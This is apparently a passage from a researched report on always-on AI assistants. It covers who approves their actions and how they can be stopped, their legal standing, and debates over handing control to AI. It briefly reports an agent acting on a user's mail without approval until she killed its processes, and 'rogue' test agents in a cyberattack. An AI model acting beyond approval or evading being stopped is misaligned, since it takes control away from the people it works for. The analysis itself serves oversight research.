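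The habit of watching and interrupting carries over least to always-on assistants. It suits a programmer who sits at the keyboard while Claude works for 45 seconds. An always-on assistant may answer an email while its user is asleep, and sending takes an instant, so the user has no chance to interrupt. The user has to set limits beforehand, approve the message before it is sent, or find out afterwards.

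Unused capability also means something different for email. A good model can already answer the accountant and move the appointment in under a minute, so a longer time horizon would add nothing. People who insist on sending their own replies, as some of the technology writers do, may accept that the assistant could do it. They want to decide what gets sent, and a better model wouldn't necessarily change their minds.

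There is still little direct evidence on email. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built for agents, found little earlier research on agents that act in the world or on the limits placed on them. The most useful new data would cover how often people edit a draft before approving it, and how often they notice when a tester has changed the recipient.

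## How far these assistants fall short of full agency

The table below compares the cases using the six questions. The last column places each case on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user approves the assistant's actions at level 4 and only watches at level 5. These placings are judgements about how each product usually works.

| Case | What can it read and change? | Who starts the work? | Who approves each action? | How long does it run unattended? | Can its actions be undone? | Can the user stop it? | Level |
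|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Gmail and Tasks | Mail, files, connected apps, websites in Chrome | User, schedule, news event or email | User, for sending and buying | Indefinitely | Labels yes, sent mail no | Yes | 4 |
| Claude's Gmail connector | Mail | User | Automated check, or the user in Manual mode | Until it finishes the request | Labels yes, sent mail no | Yes | 5, or 4 in Manual mode |
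| Gemini in Android apps | A few ride and food apps | User | User, for orders and payments | One job | Depends on the seller | Yes, or take over | 4 |
| ChatGPT workspace agents | Apps the builder connects | Colleague, schedule, software or Slack post | User, unless the builder removes the prompt | Indefinitely | Sent mail no | Administrators can suspend it | 4, or 5 without prompts |
| Copilot Cowork | Work mail, calendar, Teams, files | User or schedule | User, sometimes in advance | Indefinitely, on a schedule | Sent mail no | Yes | 4 |
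| ChatGPT dots | Connected apps, signed-in websites | Dot or user | User, for payments and bookings | Indefinitely | Sent mail no | Yes, by pausing it | 4, or 5 for research |
| Muse and Claude Duet | Connected apps | Assistant or user | User, for riskier actions | Indefinitely | Sent mail no | Yes, by disconnecting apps | 4, or 5 for sorting |
| OpenClaw, in Yue's case | Her mail and the whole computer | Yue, then the agent | Nobody | Until she killed it | Only from the trash or a backup | Only at the computer | 5 |
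| Claude Code, in early 2026 | Project files and commands | User | User, or nobody with auto-approve | Median turn of 45 seconds | Often, by restoring an earlier version | Yes, by interrupting | 4, or 5 with auto-approve |

Most of these assistants can read without a prompt, none can take back a sent email, and someone can always shut off their access. They differ more in who starts the work and who approves it, and a product can restrict one without restricting the other. For example, a dot can start a job that nobody requested but has to ask before it books anything, while Claude's Gmail connector never starts a job but can send a reply without asking.

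The limits a product sets are a poor guide to how much control its users give it. Perplexity's Comet keeps working by itself once started, but fewer than one in ten email requests to it involved sending. Siegler lets three assistants sort his mail but rejects every draft they write. Many heavy users of Claude Code, however, turned off prompts that were on by default. These habits ordinarily determine how much control a person gives up, but when something goes wrong, as it did for Yue, the damage can extend to everything the product permits.

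### What the AI Agent Index found

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* compared 12 chat assistants, 5 agents that operate a browser or device, and 13 business platforms as of December 31, 2025. Its researchers chose these 30 products from 95 candidates and recorded 45 pieces of information about each from public documents and demos, without testing how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30.

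To qualify, a product had to reach at least level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale and reliably make three or more tool calls by itself. The researchers then gave most products a range of levels based on the roles open to the user. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* shows how this worked. That product got levels 2 to 4:

- Level 2, because the user can take over the work and hand it back.
- Level 3, because the agent can ask for the user's views.
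- Level 4, because it can sometimes carry on if the user doesn't answer.

Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3, and browser agents at 4 or 5. Business platforms were at 1 or 2 while someone was building an agent, and often at 3 to 5 once it was running. A range is more accurate than a single number, but buyers can't tell from it which level they will get on a given day.

The makers disclosed less than a careful buyer would want about how users can approve an agent's actions or stop it. Three coding tools required confirmation for sensitive operations such as editing files, and four browser agents asked for it only at high-risk steps such as payments. Twenty of the 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. The researchers found no documented way to do this for four products that act autonomously, including IBM's watsonx and HubSpot's Breeze. They relied on public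 information, so those products may still have a stop button, but a customer couldn't confirm it before buying. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

The Index is most out of date on chat assistants. It described Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT as carrying out one set of actions and then waiting for the next prompt. During 2026 all three companies released assistants that can start work on a schedule or by themselves. Some ordinary Gmail users can now have an assistant start a job when an email arrives, which the Index described as a feature of business platforms.

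### The parts of full agency

**Setting aims.** Dots come closest to setting their own aims, because a user can give one a broad goal and let it choose the tasks. But every task still serves the user's goal, which the user can change or drop. The main obstacle is that OpenAI designed dots to work for somebody. It is harder to judge whether a current model could choose sensible aims of its own and pursue them for months, because none of these products allows it.

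Very little still stops assistants from starting work on their own. Dots, Muse and Duet all look through connected accounts for things to do, so the user may not need to decide anything after connecting an account. Cost has also been a limit, because dots need so much computing power.

OpenClaw acts most freely without approval, since it runs commands without asking unless its user changes the settings. The commercial products do less without approval because their makers' rules limit them. For example, Duet asks before every payment, even if the user has approved many before. Such rules partly make up for the models' remaining vulnerability to prompt injection.

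**Holding money and accounts.** A dot can use saved passwords and, once the user has passed a Face ID check, pay through ChatGPT Wallet. The 1Password customer went further in one respect, by giving OpenClaw its own computer and email address. But people own all of these things. American agency law, which governs what one party may do on another's behalf, treats programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", according to a passage quoted in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, by the lawyer Zefang Wu. A program can't legally own property or owe a debt, so a dot couldn't own the money it spends even if OpenAI removed every approval prompt.

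An AI assistant can get practical control of money more easily than ownership of it, because any software that holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend from it. Outside companies also make it harder for assistants to use ordinary accounts. Chinese banks told customers to disable Doubao, and Resy has threatened to delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

**Making binding commitments.** An assistant can probably bind its user to a contract, though it can't bind itself. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, two pieces of software can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, in the wording of the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*. Every US state except New York has adopted the act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that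 AI shopping agents can probably make binding purchases under the act.

The legal position is less certain when the assistant gets something wrong. Proskauer describes a framework for electronic signatures and records that predates such agents. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) uses the hypothetical example of an agent that buys enough self-heating mugs to keep a hundred servings of matcha tea warm, and asks whether the purchase binds a user who never authorised anything like it. The act has provisions on errors, but the answer may depend on what the user did authorise, which can be hard to establish. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* notes that a user's consent may be spread across the original request, the standing settings and the payment, and that the user may never see the checkout page.

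Cripps' *Artificial acceptance* (2026) explains that, under British law, a seller's terms bind a customer only if the seller brought them sufficiently to the customer's attention before the contract. If only the assistant saw the terms, a court would have to decide whether that was enough. Even so, the law already allows much of what a dot might commit its user to. OpenAI sets a firmer limit by requiring the user to approve payments and bookings.

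**Continuing against the user's wishes.** Yue's agent comes closest to this, but she could still kill its processes without the model's cooperation. A dot runs on OpenAI's machines, so its user relies on OpenAI's pause button, but OpenAI can also switch the machines off.

Limited ability may be less of a barrier to full agency than these products suggest. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) listed a July attack by hundreds of "rogue" OpenAI test agents among recent cyberattacks involving AI agents. These weren't consumer assistants, and "rogue" doesn't necessarily mean that nobody could stop them. Still, the attack is a reason to rely on controlling the computers and accounts that agents use, rather than on the model to follow instructions.

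### Who answers for an assistant's acts

Since the assistant can't have obligations to anyone, responsibility has to fall on a person or a company. The makers tend to put it on the user, as Google does for Gemini in Android apps and Microsoft does for Copilot. That is reasonable when the user has read and approved an email, but much less so when the software failed to show the prompt it was designed to show.

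Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, discussed Yue's inbox at Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in March 2026. She then criticised technology companies for "accountability laundering", meaning escaping blame by saying that the algorithm did it. According to Ahmed, she wants full transparency and an end-to-end audit that would show what went wrong and who is responsible. The Index gives her complaint some support, because only 10 of its 30 products provided detailed records of the agent's actions along with its visible reasoning. Without such a record, a user may be unable to prove that the software was at fault.

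California has already ruled out the excuse Crawford described. Since January 1, 2026, businesses there have been unable to avoid blame by claiming that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. The rule covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). If the accountant's firm runs an agent that emails a client's tax details to a stranger, and the client sues, neither the firm nor the agent's maker can defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own. Either can still argue that it didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it, and the law doesn't settle how the two should divide any damages.

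The leading court case concerns access rather than agreements. Amazon sued Perplexity because Comet's assistant shopped in customers' password-protected Amazon accounts, allegedly without identifying itself as an AI agent. On March 9, 2026, a district court barred Perplexity from doing this, reasoning that the customers' permission wasn't enough without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on August 4. It was the first appeals court to consider how federal anti-hacking law applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

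The court's reasoning depended on how Comet works:

1. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's own computer.
2. It sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions on where to go next.
4. The user's computer communicates with Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so the court held that it was probably the user who had "accessed" Amazon, with the assistant's help. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that the ruling was preliminary, covered only two anti-hacking laws, and left Amazon free to make other claims, such as breach of its terms of service.

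Always-on assistants may fall outside this reasoning. A dot's browser runs on OpenAI's computers and Muse runs on a machine in the cloud, so in both cases the company's computers contact the website. The court left open whether a company with more control over its agent would count as gaining access itself. Wu argues that courts should ask whose task the agent was doing, rather than where the computer was, and should presume that the agent had the user's permission unless the company was using the visit for its own purposes.

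His test works well when a user asks for printer paper, but it is harder to apply when a dot signs in to a shop without being asked because it detected a price drop. A broad goal such as saving money might cover the visit. But OpenAI also benefits when a dot finds more to do, and a court might struggle to separate the user's purpose from the company's.

### The dispute of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI executives began arguing publicly about a much larger transfer of decisions, to superintelligent systems far surpassing people. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He called this a "silent consensus", based on a feeling that the outcome was inevitable rather than agreement that it was good. His essay adapted from the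 lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), gives his own views and not necessarily OpenAI's. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reported a similar view from someone building AI at a large lab, who didn't want the outcome but saw no alternative once superintelligence arrives.

Mills (2026) reported on November 25, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to AI systems. Supporters of this view argue that if statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman had spoken against a handover without naming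 Anthropic.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He thought the report had blurred the difference between handing governance to AI and letting it complete a task. He called handing over governance "a terrible idea", even if it would be more efficient. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his view is "mixed" on letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He thinks this could save many lives, but that some uses may need to slow down or stop, for instance where AI helps build the next AI systems without enough human supervision. Axios stood by its report, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

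All the assistants in the table are on the task side of Amodei's line. None of them governs anybody, and moving an accountant's appointment doesn't threaten self-determination. But the line is less clear for ongoing work. Suppose an official at a benefits office lets an assistant choose which appeals she sees first. Sorting each letter is a task, but over a year the assistant would influence who gets a prompt hearing and who gives up waiting, even though the official would still sign every decision.

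Garrison Lovely, a journalist who criticises the AI industry, rejects the distinction for a different reason. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), Lovely argues that replacing people's work with machines is itself undemocratic because nobody voted for it. This objection is to how companies introduce the technology, so it would apply even if assistants asked before every action.

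Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). The product comparison partly supports him. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all sell assistants that watch a person's accounts and start work unasked, with similar limits on payments. But the products differ in how they handle ordinary email, where Anthropic's default is looser than Google's, Meta's or Microsoft's.

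Altman and Greg Brockman set out OpenAI's position on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building smarter AI but also to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This goes further than promising to keep approval prompts, but it concerns future systems and doesn't change what a dot may do today.

### Whether small delegations add up

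The worry is that people could hand over their whole lives to an assistant gradually, even if they are unlikely to do it in one decision. They might let it sort the mail, then answer routine messages, then deal with the bills. Each step is sensible given the one before. After a few years, they may no longer know what they have agreed to or with whom, and they would have to relearn the work to take it back. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears something similar for whole societies. Castro quotes his prediction that within 5 to 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science.

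Small decisions that people delegate can also add up across many users. Suppose a million users let the same model choose between two about equally good internet providers, and would have split evenly if they had chosen for themselves. If a slight bias in the model shifts the split to 55 to 45, one provider gains 50,000 customers, and no user has lost anything they could notice. Nearly all the products in the AI Agent Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a bias in one model could affect many assistants at once.

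There are also good reasons to think that people keep control when they delegate to an assistant. They delegate tasks separately and can take one back without giving up the rest. Letting an assistant file newsletters, however many, is not equivalent to letting it sign a contract. People have long left such work to secretaries and accountants, and somebody who spends less time on email may have more control over the things they care about. Some users also set a definite limit, as Siegler does at drafting.

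It is uncertain whether people would keep stopping there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, opposes a handover of control but expects very strong forces to push towards one if anybody builds superintelligence. A milder version of that pressure already exists at work. If one accountant answers clients within a minute because an agent sends the replies, a rival who reads every draft will look slow and may drop the approval prompt without wanting to.

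No number of small permissions would give an assistant full agency. Letting it send mail, pay bills and book appointments doesn't give it aims of its own or stop somebody from switching it off. People could still lose a great deal of control without any assistant gaining full agency, and much of that control would go to the companies that choose the default settings, as it did when Anthropic switched subscribers to Auto mode.
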